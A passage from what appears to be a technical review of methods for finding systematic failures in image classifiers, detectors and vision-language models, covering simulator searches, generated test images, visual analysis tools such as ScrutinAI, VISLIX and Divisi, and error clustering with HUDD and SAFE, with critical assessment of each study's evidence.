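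In the real maps, the classifier often misread thin, broken fives. It also misread bold fives with part of the figure closed into a circle, as in a 6 or a 9. The probabilities in the maps do not estimate how often the classifier fails in use, because the program keeps altering digits that the classifier is already close to misreading. The classifier was right on 99.8% of ordinary test images, yet one version of the search produced about 7,300 misread digits in an hour.

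People had to choose the axes. Three of the researchers described sample digits in their own words, agreed on four features, and looked for a formula that matched their ratings of each feature. They dropped smoothness because they often disagreed about it and the best formula barely correlated with their ratings.

The choice mattered even more for the car. A map of the number of bends against the sharpness of the tightest bend had no region where failure was likely. Maps that used the car's average position in its lane did show such regions clearly. But failure here meant leaving the lane, so these maps are little help in identifying which roads to avoid.

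### From real failures to simulator rules

In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) developed a method, SEDE, that starts from real failures, because a map of simulated failures does not show which of them also occur in real images. They tested it on three networks for monitoring people in cars. Two estimated which way a head was turned, and the third located points on the face, such as those outlining the mouth.

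SEDE first groups the real images on which a network failed, according to which neurons contributed most to the network's answer. For each group, it then runs three searches over a simulator's settings. The first looks for varied images that resemble the group. The second looks for similar images that the network gets wrong, and the third for close neighbours of those failures that the network gets right. A rule-learning program then finds the settings that separate failures from correct answers.

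One example for head pose has five rules, which apply in order:

- If the head is turned sideways by more than 50.34 degrees, the network fails.
- If it is turned by less than 13.34 degrees, the network is right.
- If it is tilted by more than 60 degrees and turned by more than 30, the network fails.
- If it is tilted by 60 degrees or less, the network is right.
- In all other cases, the network fails.

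For a head turned by 40 degrees, these rules predict failure at a tilt of 65 degrees and a correct answer at a tilt of 20 degrees.

Fahmy and colleagues generated new images that matched the rules and measured accuracy on them. They also retrained each network with such images and tested it on real photographs.

| Network | Random simulated images | Simulated images matching the rules | Real images, before retraining | Real images, after SEDE | Real images, after adding random simulated images |
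|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simple simulator | 87.0% | 6.2–79.8% | 51.7% | 56.2% | 44.3% |
| Head pose, detailed simulator | 85.2% | 34.0–66.6% | 51.0% | 69.7% | 55.6% |
| Points on the face | 43.2% | 2.0–39.2% | 80.1% | 86.1% | 77.4% |

The low accuracy on images matching the rules confirms the rules only for simulated images. The retraining results are better evidence that the rules capture real weaknesses, since retraining on random simulated images made two of the three networks worse. However, the real test images for head pose all showed one person. For every method, the researchers also kept whichever of three retrained networks was most accurate on the test images, which probably overstates the gains somewhat.

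The table also shows that accuracy on simulated images can be a poor guide to accuracy on real ones. The head-pose networks scored about 35 points lower on real images than on simulated ones, while the face-point network scored 37 points higher.

SEDE could not explain 5 of the 31 groups of failures. It generated no matching images for four of them. For the fifth, it found no images that made the network fail, possibly because jewellery caused the failures and the simulator could not render it.

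More recent simulator work has tried to reduce the computation that searches need and to make the causes of failures easier to isolate. *DreamTest* (2026) trains a model to imitate the simulator, searches for failures in the imitation, and uses the simulator only to check the candidates. With 50 simulator runs, it generally found more kinds of failure than the methods it was compared with. In one driving task, though, one search algorithm did better with less accurate imitations, because their errors helped it leave a region of known failures.

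*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) changed one property of a scene at a time, such as the pedestrian's size or the weather. In fog, the detector consistently missed children and sometimes detected adults late. The detector was already unreliable for both groups in the unchanged scene, so some differences between settings may be ordinary variation between runs.

### Writing the operational design domain into prompts

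An image generator can attempt any scene that can be described in a sentence, whereas a simulator can draw only what its developers have built into it. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) used this flexibility to test classifiers on combinations of properties that are seldom photographed. Their method, PromptAttack, turns the properties in an ODD into prompts for Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator.

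For pictures of minivans, they varied viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. They tested only 1,230 of these, using a technique called combinatorial testing. A small example shows how it works. Three properties with two values each have eight combinations, but these four contain every possible pair of values:

| Size | Colour | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Orange | Snow |
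| Small | White | Sun |
| Large | Orange | Sun |
| Large | White | Snow |

Metzen and colleagues tested combinations of properties that together covered every set of three values. A weakness that depends on three properties therefore occurs in at least one tested combination, but the test can miss a weakness that depends on four or five.

The program generated 16 images for each combination and ranked the combinations by the classifier's median confidence. The median limits the effect of a few badly drawn images.

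The search found that several classifiers mistook small orange minivans, seen from behind in a snowy forest, for snowplows. Changing one property at a time did not fool one of the classifiers, ViT-B/16, but it labelled 300 of 1,000 images as snowplows when all the properties were changed together. Metzen and colleagues suggest that this happens because snowplows are more often orange and photographed in snow than minivans are, and because a plow would be hidden from behind. In a second experiment, one classifier labelled up to 25% of the generated images of some groups of African men as apes.

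### Failures of the image generators

Image generators have systematic weaknesses too. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched for them in two versions of Stable Diffusion, SD1.5 and SDXL Turbo. The search used a list of 758 things to draw, such as "dog" or "screwdriver", and 437 attributes, such as colours, materials and actions. The program tried each thing alone, then with one attribute, then with two. It generated 25 images per combination, and a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, answered multiple-choice questions about what they showed. A combination counted as a failure if its success rate was below 80%.

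The full search would have covered about 7.4 million combinations. Chen and colleagues shortened it by assuming that adding attributes only makes a prompt harder. If the generator failed on "dog", the program skipped "jumping dog". There are exceptions, such as "a red strawberry", which can be easier to draw than "a strawberry", but the researchers consider them rare.

A small network also learned to predict which combinations would fail, so the program could try those first. With two attributes, the program found 50,000 failures in SD1.5 after trying about 65,000 combinations. At the average failure rate for that stage, finding as many in random order would have taken about 114,000.

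The search found 247,430 failing combinations in SD1.5 and 439,942 in SDXL Turbo, although SDXL Turbo is the better model. SDXL Turbo failed on fewer of the simple prompts (12% of things without attributes, compared with 21% for SD1.5), so the program went on to test it on many more complicated ones. Typical failures were drawing a paper aeroplane instead of a paper helicopter and a round cake instead of an oval one.

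Some of these failures are probably mistakes by the model that judged the images, which agreed with people on 96% of the objects but only 85% of the attributes. If all the disagreements were correct images that the model wrongly rejected, about one attribute in six would score below 80% on 25 images, even if the generator drew every attribute perfectly.

Things and attributes on which SD1.5 did poorly tended to be rare in a sample of its training data. This does not prove that rarity caused the failures, and the model also failed on some fairly common things, such as badminton.

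These results matter for PromptAttack because Metzen and colleagues used SD1.5 to create their test images. When Chen and colleagues added one attribute to an object, SD1.5 fell below the 80% threshold on 84% of the combinations they tried. An engineer who asks such a generator for an unusual pedestrian can't assume the picture will show one.

### When the image causes the failure

The main objection to synthetic tests is that a flaw in the generated image, rather than its subject, may cause the failure. The generator may have produced something that isn't a minivan, in which case the classifier's rejection is correct. Or the minivan may be recognisable but have textures or edges that no photograph would have.

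In the first of two checks, Metzen and colleagues gave the same images to different classifiers. VGG16, an older network, mistook 25% of the minivans for snowplows, but the newer ConvNeXt-B mistook only 1%, so most of the images must have contained a recognisable minivan. Odd textures in the images could still have caused VGG16's errors, because it may be more sensitive to them than ConvNeXt-B.

Second, they found 16 real photographs that matched the description. VGG16 mistook 8 of them for snowplows, so its weakness also appeared on real images. ConvNeXt-B mistook 6 (38%), compared with only 1% of the synthetic images. Although the sample is small, chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference. The synthetic test correctly identified a difficult subgroup, but it made ConvNeXt-B look much safer on that subgroup than it was.

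Synthetic tests can also miss weaknesses. Metzen and colleagues point out that if a generator cannot produce images of people from a marginalised group, the search will not find a classifier's failures on them. Some properties, such as the exact layout of a scene, are also hard to put into words.

Researchers can test whether a simulated failure also occurs in reality by staging the scene. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) compared simulated failures to detect stop signs with two real drives, at 10 and 25 mph, in which a person partly hid the sign. In the faster drive, the networks gave the same wrong output, that there was no sign, as they had in some of the simulations. The paper concludes that the simulations accurately reflect real performance. Two drives can show that this kind of failure also happens on the road, but they are too few to show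 that it happens as often as in simulation.

*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) finds rendered car interiors that a model describes wrongly. As a check, it then rebuilds the scenes with real objects and compares the model's descriptions.

### Training a model to ask hard questions

Using real photographs and generating only the questions avoids artefacts of image generation. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one vision-language model to find questions that another answers wrongly. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward.

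The system has three parts. The questioner looks at a photograph and writes two questions. The answerer, which is the model under test, tries to answer them and does not change during training. A larger model, the verifier, checks that each question is clear, requires the image and has one definite answer, then decides whether the answerer got it right. The reward for a question is

$$R = a\,(\delta_{\text{meaning}} + \delta_{\text{wording}})\,V\,(1-C) - b\,(1-V).$$

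$V$ is 1 for a valid question and 0 for an invalid one, $C$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and $a$ and $b$ are fixed weights. The questioner therefore earns reward only for valid questions that the answerer gets wrong, and loses reward for invalid ones.

The two $\delta$ terms reward variety. $\delta_{\text{meaning}}$ is high if the question differs in meaning from earlier questions about the same photograph that the answerer got wrong. $\delta_{\text{wording}}$ is $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of stored questions that begin with the same two words. A question starting with "How many" scores 1 if no stored question starts that way, and 0.1 if nine do.

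The main experiment used 1,000 photographs. A small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, wrote the questions and answered them, and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the results.

| Questioner | Valid questions | Wrong answers to valid questions | Distinct skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.7% | 32.2% | 109 |
| ConMe, an earlier prompting method | 76.6% | 39.9% | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.4% | 47.6% | 126 |
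| Reinforcement learning after training on known failures | 86.7% | 50.7% | 109 |
| Reinforcement learning without the variety rewards | 89.7% | 66.7% | 108 |

The last row shows the questioner without those rewards. It elicited the most wrong answers, but did so by repeating a narrow set of question types. Variety matters because a search that maximises only the number of failures can keep finding the same one.

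These error rates depend on the questioner as well as the model under test. A newer answerer, Qwen3-VL-8B, was wrong on 29% of questions from the small questioner but 39% of those from a larger one. A low error rate may therefore mean only that the questioner was weak. Questions about traffic signs remained hard at every size tested. With the larger questioner, all three answerers got at least 51% of them wrong.

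Badly written questions, like badly drawn images, can make a model appear to fail. For example, a question about which traffic light was immediately left of a train and "south-west of the stop sign above it" could confuse a person too. Human raters agreed with 80% of Gemini's judgements about whether a question was valid and 75% of its judgements about whether the answer was wrong. This agreement is high enough to find weaknesses worth investigating, but an engineer would need to check the questions by hand before relying on a particular failure rate.

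### Choosing which examples people should label

Sometimes the relevant inputs already exist, but nobody has recorded which subgroup they belong to. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) studies how to find a subgroup's members with as few human labels as possible.

The search begins with a single error. Asked whether London or Montreal is further north, GPT-5 answered Montreal, perhaps because it associates cold cities with the north. A program could then look for a similar case, such as whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south. GPT-5 got that wrong too. A person judges whether the two errors belong to the same subgroup, and the program updates its definition of the subgroup and picks another example to check.

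The experiments used online comments from a dataset for detecting toxic language. The subgroups were already known, so the researchers could hide the labels and reveal them one at a time. Some subgroups were defined by identity, such as "female" or "Christian", and others by reactions, such as "disagree". A classifier learned to predict whether a comment belonged to a given subgroup.

They compared two ways of representing a comment. One was an ordinary embedding from Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. The other came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the language model's internal numbers as a longer list of mostly zeros. Ideally, each nonzero entry corresponds to a feature that a person could recognise.

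The table gives the best results for the "disagree" subgroup. A support vector machine (SVM) is a simple classifier. Here it separates the groups with a flat boundary.

| Representation | Classifier | Accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 of 12,504 |
| Embedding | SVM | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 of 12,416 |
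| Sparse autoencoder | SVM | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The best result used only 2% of the labels and came close to the accuracy reached with all of them, but it required careful tuning of the neural network. The sparse autoencoder helped the SVM, which needed little tuning, but not the neural network.

The most efficient strategy was to request labels for the comments on which the classifier was least certain, ahead of picking comments at random or choosing a varied selection. With an SVM, identity subgroups needed only a few hundred labels, probably because their comments share obvious words. For "disagree" and "sad", the SVM improved little before it had about 1,000 labels.

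The accuracy figures measure how well the classifier recognised members of the subgroup, not how well any model detected toxic comments. They are also hard to judge without knowing how common the subgroup is. If 80% of comments were outside it, a classifier that always predicted "no" would be 80% accurate.

The researchers already knew which subgroups to look for, so the experiment shows only that people can mark out a suspected subgroup with little effort. Finding an unsuspected one is harder, because someone must first notice an error and guess what kind of input it represents.

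## Interactive visual tools for inspecting failures

A ranked list gives the description, size and error rate of each weak subgroup. An engineer cannot tell from these whether the failures have something else in common, or whether the labels used to count them are right. Someone has to look at the images, but a test set usually contains far too many to view one by one. Visual analysis tools help people choose which images to open and compare what they see with the rest of the data.

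A typical tool combines a searchable table of metadata, several charts and an image viewer. The displays are linked, so when a user selects points in one chart, the other charts and the viewer show the same inputs. In the invented test set, an engineer could select the 80 missed pedestrians who were partly occluded and wore dark clothing, plot where each one stood in the image, and open the pictures behind any cluster. If most of the pictures came from one camera with a dirty lens, clothing would be a poor explanation for the misses.

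### The hypothesis cycle

Haedecke, Mock and Akila (2022), in *ScrutinAI*, describe this work as a cycle, which they adapted from earlier models of visual analysis:

1. The analyst looks over the data and the model's outputs and notices something odd.
2. They form a hypothesis about a property that people can name, such as "the model misses pedestrians near the edge of the image".
3. They filter the data for inputs that bear on the hypothesis.
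4. They inspect those inputs, then accept the hypothesis, reject it or replace it with a better one.
5. They report what they learned to the developers, who may change the model, the labels or the metadata.

ScrutinAI is a browser-based tool from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. It reads a table of metadata and the model's stored predictions, so the analyst does not need access to the network. Haedecke and colleagues chose human annotations over embeddings because they consider annotations more robust and easier to understand. The tool therefore cannot plot a property that nobody recorded, although an analyst may still notice it in the images. In a journal article also titled *ScrutinAI*, Haedecke, Mock and Akila (2023) added a search for similar images, which lets an analyst look for more examples of an unrecorded property. They also named auditors as possible users.

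In 2022 the team argued that algorithms could not automate this kind of analysis, because deciding which properties matter takes human understanding. Language models have since taken over part of the work. HiBug2 proposes attributes, and GH-ESD, by Zhang and colleagues, writes and tests hypotheses without human help.

### Forty missed pedestrians

Haedecke and colleagues demonstrated the cycle on an unfinished version of a pedestrian detector trained on computer-generated street scenes. The metadata assigned each pedestrian a safety category, with category 1 for those most dangerous to miss. The analysts filtered for unoccluded category 1 pedestrians that the detector had missed and found forty.

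The analysts suspected that position mattered, so they plotted each person's horizontal position in the image. All but four were at the edges. When the analysts opened the pictures, they found that the frame cut off most of these people, leaving them barely visible. The filter for unoccluded pedestrians had let them through, presumably because nothing stood in front of them.

Next, the analysts plotted position against the number of visible pixels. The plot showed that some of the missed pedestrians were large, including one standing in plain view in the middle of the image. The detector missed this person even though it had found people sitting in a tree or hiding behind one.

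Haedecke and colleagues concluded that the detector performed poorly on some large pedestrians and that the category 1 label was unfair when it applied to people who were almost invisible. They reported both problems to the developers, who made improvements for the next release.

The evidence about the label is strong, because anyone can check it by looking at the pictures. The evidence for a systematic weakness on large pedestrians is much weaker, because the query returned only misses. Four misses would be a miss rate of 1% if the test set contained 400 large pedestrians in plain view, but 50% if it contained eight. To calculate the actual rate, the analysts would have to remove the "missed" filter and count everyone who matched the other conditions. Haedecke and colleagues did not report that count. Even a single miss deserves investigation, but it could be an isolated error.

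Changing the label so that people at the edge of the image no longer count as category 1 would improve the detector's score without making any of them safer. Engineers would still need to show that another camera, or a slightly later image from the same one, gives the vehicle a proper view of them.

Computer-generated scenes pose a further problem because they may reuse the same few human figures many times. ScrutinAI shows the figure's identifier when the analyst points at a pedestrian. If only one figure wears a certain hat and the detector keeps missing that figure, the hat may be irrelevant. The analyst would need to put the hat on other figures to find out whether it matters.

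### Network errors and disagreement between radiologists

An error rate is only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it, and medical experts often disagree about the right label. *Using ScrutinAI for Visual Inspection of DNN Performance* (Görge, Haedecke and Mock, 2023) examines a network that detects bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The researchers tested it on 490 scans, each labelled separately by three senior radiologists. They treated a second team, which had published its own combined labels for these scans, as a fourth radiologist.

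They first changed which radiologist's labels counted as correct. The network's accuracy was 88.0% against the third radiologist and 92.4% against the fourth. The third had reported bleeding in 193 scans and the fourth in 217.

They then grouped the scans by how many of the four had reported bleeding. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts. The paper gives 61% and 44% in the last two rows, which do not match its counts, but the trend is the same.

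| Radiologists reporting bleeding | Scans | Network reported bleeding | Network did not | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 161 | 155 | 6 | 96% |
| Three | 37 | 25 | 12 | 68% |
| Two | 28 | 11 | 17 | 39% |
| One | 25 | 3 | 22 | 12% |

The network reported no bleeding in 57 scans where at least one radiologist had seen some. All four radiologists saw bleeding in only six of these, so those six are the clearest errors. The other 51 could be mistakes by the radiologists or real bleeds that are hard to see, and Görge and colleagues acknowledge they could not tell which.

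Dismissing the 51 scans as labelling noise would therefore be wrong. The hip-fracture network described earlier did worse on subtle fractures, and radiologists are most likely to disagree about subtle bleeds. Testing a network only on scans where radiologists all agree would remove many of the hard cases and make the network look better than it is.

The tool also helped the researchers examine epidural bleeds, which lie between the skull and the brain's outer membrane. The network recognised only one of the 13 scans labelled as epidural. The researchers noticed in the table that many of these scans had high scores for subdural bleeding, which lies just beneath that membrane. They used a menu to switch the prediction column to subdural and found that the network had classified 11 of the 13 as subdural. It had usually detected the bleeding but got the type wrong, possibly because its training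 data contained few epidural cases.

The figure of 11 overstates the confusion. Six of the 13 scans also had a subdural label, so "subdural" was a correct but incomplete answer for them. The network therefore gave the wrong type on between five and seven scans. Radiologists found the distinction hard too. In four of the seven scans labelled only as epidural, at least one radiologist had reported a subdural bleed.

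Disagreement between the radiologists cannot explain all of the network's failures, however. All four reported an epidural bleed in six scans, and the network missed at least five of these. The sample is small, but these undisputed cases are better evidence of a weakness in the network than the total of 12 missed epidural cases.

### Explanations written by language models

With ScrutinAI, the analyst forms the groups and explains them. VISLIX, by Yan and colleagues, needs no metadata and suggests both groups and explanations. It crops each detected or missed object twice, once closely and once with its surroundings, and joins the embeddings of the two crops. In one example, a detector mistook three barrels for a car. The wider crop showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar, which may have caused the error.

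The program clusters only the false alarms and misses, and leaves out isolated errors. It then adds correct detections close to a cluster so that it can estimate precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds.

Two language models from 2023 produce the explanations, though newer models could replace both. LLaVA, which can process images, describes the object, the scene, the weather and the lighting. GPT-3.5, which works only from LLaVA's text, sends LLaVA up to ten further questions about each error, writes down a probable cause, and then summarises the most typical explanations in the cluster. For the 2,874 errors of one person detector, writing the individual explanations took more than 14 hours on a single graphics processor, so the tool prepares them in advance.

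VISLIX users can also define their own groups. One engineer suspected that snow made cars harder to detect and typed a description of a car in snowy weather. After adjusting how closely the results had to match, the engineer had a group with five false alarms and eight misses. The detector's estimated precision and recall on this group were 0.38 and 0.27, compared with about 0.80 and 0.78 overall.

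These estimates imply that the group contained just three correct detections, possibly because the search uses the written explanations, which exist only for errors. A correctly detected car in snow can enter the group only if its embedding is close to that of one of those errors, so the estimates are probably too low. For a fair test, the engineer would first collect every image with snow and then count both errors and correct detections. GH-ESD avoids this problem because it matches its hypotheses against both correct and incorrect regions.

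On the map of errors, one engineer noticed a dense patch that the clustering had not reported as a group, drew around it and found many pictures of people with horses. VISLIX estimated the person detector's precision there at 0.32, about half its overall figure. The same bias could affect this estimate, but the map let the engineer find the group without having to think of horses beforehand.

Engineers also found faults in the labels, as the ScrutinAI analysts had. Some cars had no label, some trucks had the label "car", and annotators had been inconsistent about whether a couch was a chair. When Yan and colleagues applied VISLIX to a widely used collection of land and water birds, they found a group of towhees, which are land birds, labelled as water birds. An automated search that relies on the labels would count a correct answer about one of these towhees as an error.

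Another tool, tested on the same bird pictures, gave extra weight to the parts of each image that the classifier relied on. It found seven groups with accuracy below 70%, and VISLIX found five, with little overlap between the two sets. Six of the other tool's groups had water in the background, while the VISLIX groups mostly involved particular species or settings. The groups that such a tool shows depend heavily on its embedding.

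### What six specialists thought of VISLIX

Yan and colleagues tested VISLIX with six specialists in driver assistance and automated driving. After a ten-minute tutorial, each used the tool for half an hour while thinking aloud. They examined models that detect cars, people, dogs and chairs in everyday photographs, not models from their own work.

Each specialist also rated written explanations for two detectors they had not examined in the tool. They agreed that 65% of these were correct, disagreed with 14% and were neutral about the rest. Two of the six found the explanations superficial. The specialists did not know the true causes either, so their ratings measure how plausible the explanations seemed. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* checked people's hypotheses about failures more directly.

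Some of the rejected explanations show where the language models went wrong. In one summary, GPT-3.5 wrote that the dog detector had mistaken towels, pillows and furniture for parts of a dog. Most of the individual explanations in that group were sound. They mentioned that the detector had found only part of a dog and that towels and pillows were nearby, and GPT-3.5 combined these two facts into a false cause. The models also often treated a tiny object as a large part of the picture, even when Yan and colleagues added its relative size to the prompt.

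A retraining test gives more objective evidence that the groups were useful. Users saved eight groups on which the person detector did poorly, and the researchers trained the detector for one more round on training images that resembled those groups. Average precision rose from 75.4% to 78.8% when they picked the images by embedding, and to 78.5% when they matched images to the written descriptions. Another round on the original training data lowered it to 72.7%. With either kind of targeted training, 15 of the 16 precision and recall figures for the eight groups improved.

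The researchers did not retrain the detector on the groups the clustering alone had found, so the test cannot show how much the users contributed. They also measured the improvement on the same validation images in which the users had found the groups.

### Overlap and coverage in Divisi

The top entries in a ranked list of subgroups often describe mostly the same inputs. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) presents a tool that makes these overlaps visible. It works on tables of properties, including text that a program has converted into a table.

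Divisi speeds up the search by picking a sample of rows, 100 by default, and considering only subgroups that contain at least one of them. With a random sample of 100, a subgroup that makes up 5% of the data will almost certainly be included, but one that makes up 1% has a 37% chance of being missed. Users can reduce this risk by taking a larger sample or by sampling only from rows the model got wrong.

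Users can change how much weight the ranking of subgroups gives to error rate, to the share of all errors a subgroup covers, and to the simplicity of its description. The list reorders immediately, so engineers do not have to choose one formula in advance. A map places similar inputs close together and outlines each selected subgroup in a different colour, showing which subgroups overlap and which errors fall outside all of them.

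Sivaraman and colleagues applied Divisi to about 75,000 records, each containing a request to a language model and two responses rated for safety. They described the requests using 5,000 groups of related words, and the search took about six seconds. When a request contained words for both law enforcement personnel and laws, both responses were unsafe 84% of the time. When the researchers switched off one condition at a time, the rate was 80% for enforcement words alone and 52% for legal words alone, so the legal words added little to the description.

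Divisi guards against chance findings by searching one part of the data and displaying error rates from another. This protection weakens if the user keeps adjusting the ranking and editing subgroups while watching the displayed rates, because the user is then searching the second part too. A subgroup that ranks first after fifty adjustments needs a further check on data that nobody has looked at.

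In a user study, 13 data scientists each spent about an hour using Divisi to analyse a survey of airline passengers and the errors of a classifier trained on it. Nine used its map. One had thought their chosen subgroups were representative until they saw on the map that "many errors are missing". Five wondered whether some patterns were due to chance or misleading correlations, which they could not determine with the tool. Six found the map hard to understand at first.

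### What the user studies measured

In the larger *VLSlice* (2023) study, 22 participants used an interactive tool to group unlabelled images that a vision-and-language model treated similarly, and they quickly formed varied and coherent groups. This measures what users can do with a tool more directly than asking their opinion of it. But without correct answers for the images, nobody can tell whether the model performs poorly on any of the groups.

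| Tool | What it needs | People in the published test | What the test recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScrutinAI, pedestrians | Metadata, stored predictions, images | The tool's developers | Two findings passed to the model's developers |
| ScrutinAI, brain scans | The same, with labels from several experts | The researchers themselves | Findings about the network and the labels |
| VISLIX | Images, true boxes, the detector's boxes | Six driving specialists | Comments, ratings, effect of retraining |
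| Divisi | A table of properties and outcomes | 13 data scientists | Comments and observed use |
| *VLSlice* | Unlabelled images, a vision-and-language model | 22 users | Speed, variety and coherence of groups |

The evidence for ScrutinAI comes from case studies, and the evidence for VISLIX and Divisi comes largely from the opinions of people who tried them briefly. None of these studies planted a known weakness to check whether users could find it and explain it correctly, or compared users of the tool with people who had only a ranked list and a folder of images. Sivaraman and colleagues explain that they had no obvious baseline because data scientists have no standard way of analysing subgroups, but a plain list would have been a reasonable substitute.

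Researchers have also tested whether AI agents can operate visual analysis tools in place of people. *WidgetVA* (2026) measured this on general data analysis tasks, not on the failures of neural networks. In one test condition, agents sometimes operated the tool largely correctly and still drew the wrong conclusion. This happened in 3.8% of attempts with a GPT model, 13.5% with a Gemini model and 16.8% with a Qwen model. In other cases, agents chose the wrong operation. Some tasks required them to select a region of a chart of prices and revenues, but they filtered by category instead and answered from the whole chart.

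A similar mistake in ScrutinAI, such as leaving out the filter for unoccluded pedestrians, would change the count but leave the written report just as convincing. Human analysts can make this mistake too. Haedecke and colleagues planned to have ScrutinAI record an analyst's steps and generate a report from them automatically. If the record included every filter, a second person could repeat the count.

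## Tracing failures to heatmaps, concepts and parts of the network

In the brain-scan study, the researchers used ScrutinAI and found that the network often labelled epidural bleeds as subdural. They could not find out why, because the tool works only with a network's inputs and outputs. The cause affects the repair, because retraining the final layer may be enough if the network's inner layers already separate the two kinds of bleed. Otherwise, the network has to learn new visual features.

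### Passing relevance back through a network

A heatmap marks the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's answer. One way to compute it is layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the answer's score among the neurons in the layer below, according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

For a simple layer, the relevance of neuron $i$ is

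$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i\,w_{ik}^{+}}{\sum_j a_j\,w_{jk}^{+}}\,R_k.$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, the number it outputs, and $w_{ik}^{+}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ in the layer above, with negative weights counted as zero.

Suppose a neuron with relevance 0.8 receives input from two neurons below it. Their activations are 3 and 1, and both have a weight of 0.5, so they contribute 1.5 and 0.5. The relevance is divided in proportion, giving them 0.6 and 0.2, and the total stays at 0.8. A highly active neuron with a negative weight would receive no relevance.

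Stopping the calculation early gives a relevance value for every neuron in an inner layer instead of for every pixel.

### Clustering errors by neuron relevance

Comparing heatmaps by eye is slow when a network has made thousands of errors. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) introduced HUDD, a tool that automates the comparison. It relies on the assumption that errors with the same cause show similar patterns of neuron relevance.

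HUDD uses neurons' relevance values to compute the distance between each pair of misclassified test images. It starts with one image per cluster and repeatedly merges similar clusters, then chooses the number of clusters beyond which further splitting would barely make them tighter. HUDD does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. SEDE, the method that writes simulator rules, starts from groups of this kind.

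The researchers tested HUDD on six networks, four of which perform tasks that the car-sensor supplier IEE was working on. The network that estimates where a driver is looking misclassified 5,371 images, which HUDD sorted into 16 clusters. An engineer who viewed five images from each cluster would see 80, or 1.5% of the errors. The share for the other networks was between 4% and 23%.

In some clusters the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze was close to the boundary between two classes. One cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead, but the network's eight classes, such as "top left" and "bottom centre", did not include the middle. More training images with the same eight labels could not have fixed this, because the network needed a ninth class.

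HUDD can also choose images for retraining. It picks the images closest to the clusters from a pool of new, unlabelled ones, and people label only these. Accuracy rose by between 0.3 and 30.2 percentage points, but most of the gain came from having more images. When Fahmy and colleagues labelled the same number of randomly chosen images, the better of two standard retraining methods came within 0.3 to 2.1 points of HUDD. For the network that locates points on the face, accuracy rose from 45.0% to 75.2% with HUDD and to 73.8% with random images.

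### A successor that ignores the network's insides

HUDD needs access to a network's inner layers, which companies often lack when they buy finished networks. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces SAFE, which needs only the misclassified images. SAFE describes each image with features from VGG16, a separate network trained on everyday photographs, and compresses these features from 512 numbers to 256. The DBSCAN algorithm then clusters images that have enough close neighbours and leaves out isolated ones. The clusters can have any shape.

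To compare the two tools, the researchers listed risky values for the simulator's settings, meaning values likely to cause errors, such as a gaze angle on the boundary between two classes. They counted a cluster as having a plausible cause if its images had similar values for one of these settings and the average of those values was close to a risky one. They also counted how many risky values at least one cluster covered. The figures for SAFE are medians over ten versions of each network.

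| Network | Clusters with a plausible cause, HUDD | Clusters with a plausible cause, SAFE | Risky values covered, HUDD | Risky values covered, SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 86% | 86% | 71% | 92% |
| Drowsiness | 57% | 100% | 50% | 64% |
| Head pose | 88% | 90% | 60% | 80% |

The test for a plausible cause is lenient. The gaze boundaries are 45 degrees apart, and any average angle within about 11 degrees of a boundary counted as close. Half of all angles are that close, so a cluster of similar gaze angles had an even chance of passing, regardless of what caused its errors. The coverage figures are more informative, and SAFE's were better on all three networks. Retraining with images that SAFE selected improved accuracy by up to 35%.

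Attaoui and colleagues also asked 19 doctoral students to identify what the images in a cluster had in common. The students were right 89% of the time after seeing five images, 84% after ten and 74% after fifteen. The differences could be due to chance, but seeing more images didn't help much. The students chose from a list of possible causes, which is easier than naming an unexpected cause without help.

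A larger comparison supports the use of general image features. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) compares 99 combinations of features (including heatmaps of neuron relevance) and clustering methods. The researchers altered correctly classified images until the network failed, for example by darkening them or drawing a mask on a face, so they knew the cause of each new error. The best combination used features from a pretrained network, compressed them with UMAP and clustered them with DBSCAN. With the best combinations, on average 94% of the images in a cluster shared the same planted cause, and the clusters covered 97% of the planted causes.

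Engineers therefore don't need neuron relevance to group failures that have a visible cause. But the experiment planted only visible changes to the picture, which general image features are well suited to detect. It did not test failures in which a network relies on the wrong part of an unaltered picture, where heatmaps might be more useful. SAFE's clusters also contain no information about the failing network except which images it got wrong. Like Domino's clusters, they can help an engineer find the kinds of images a network fails on, but not the computation responsible.

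### Five heatmaps of the same answer

Many medical imaging tools display a heatmap beside the network's score, and a doctor may take the bright area as the reason for the score. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026), in *endoExplain*, checked whether this is correct for a network that recognises polyps (growths on the bowel wall) in colonoscopy images. From 1,000 images with known polyp outlines, they selected the 172 that the network scored at least 0.90.

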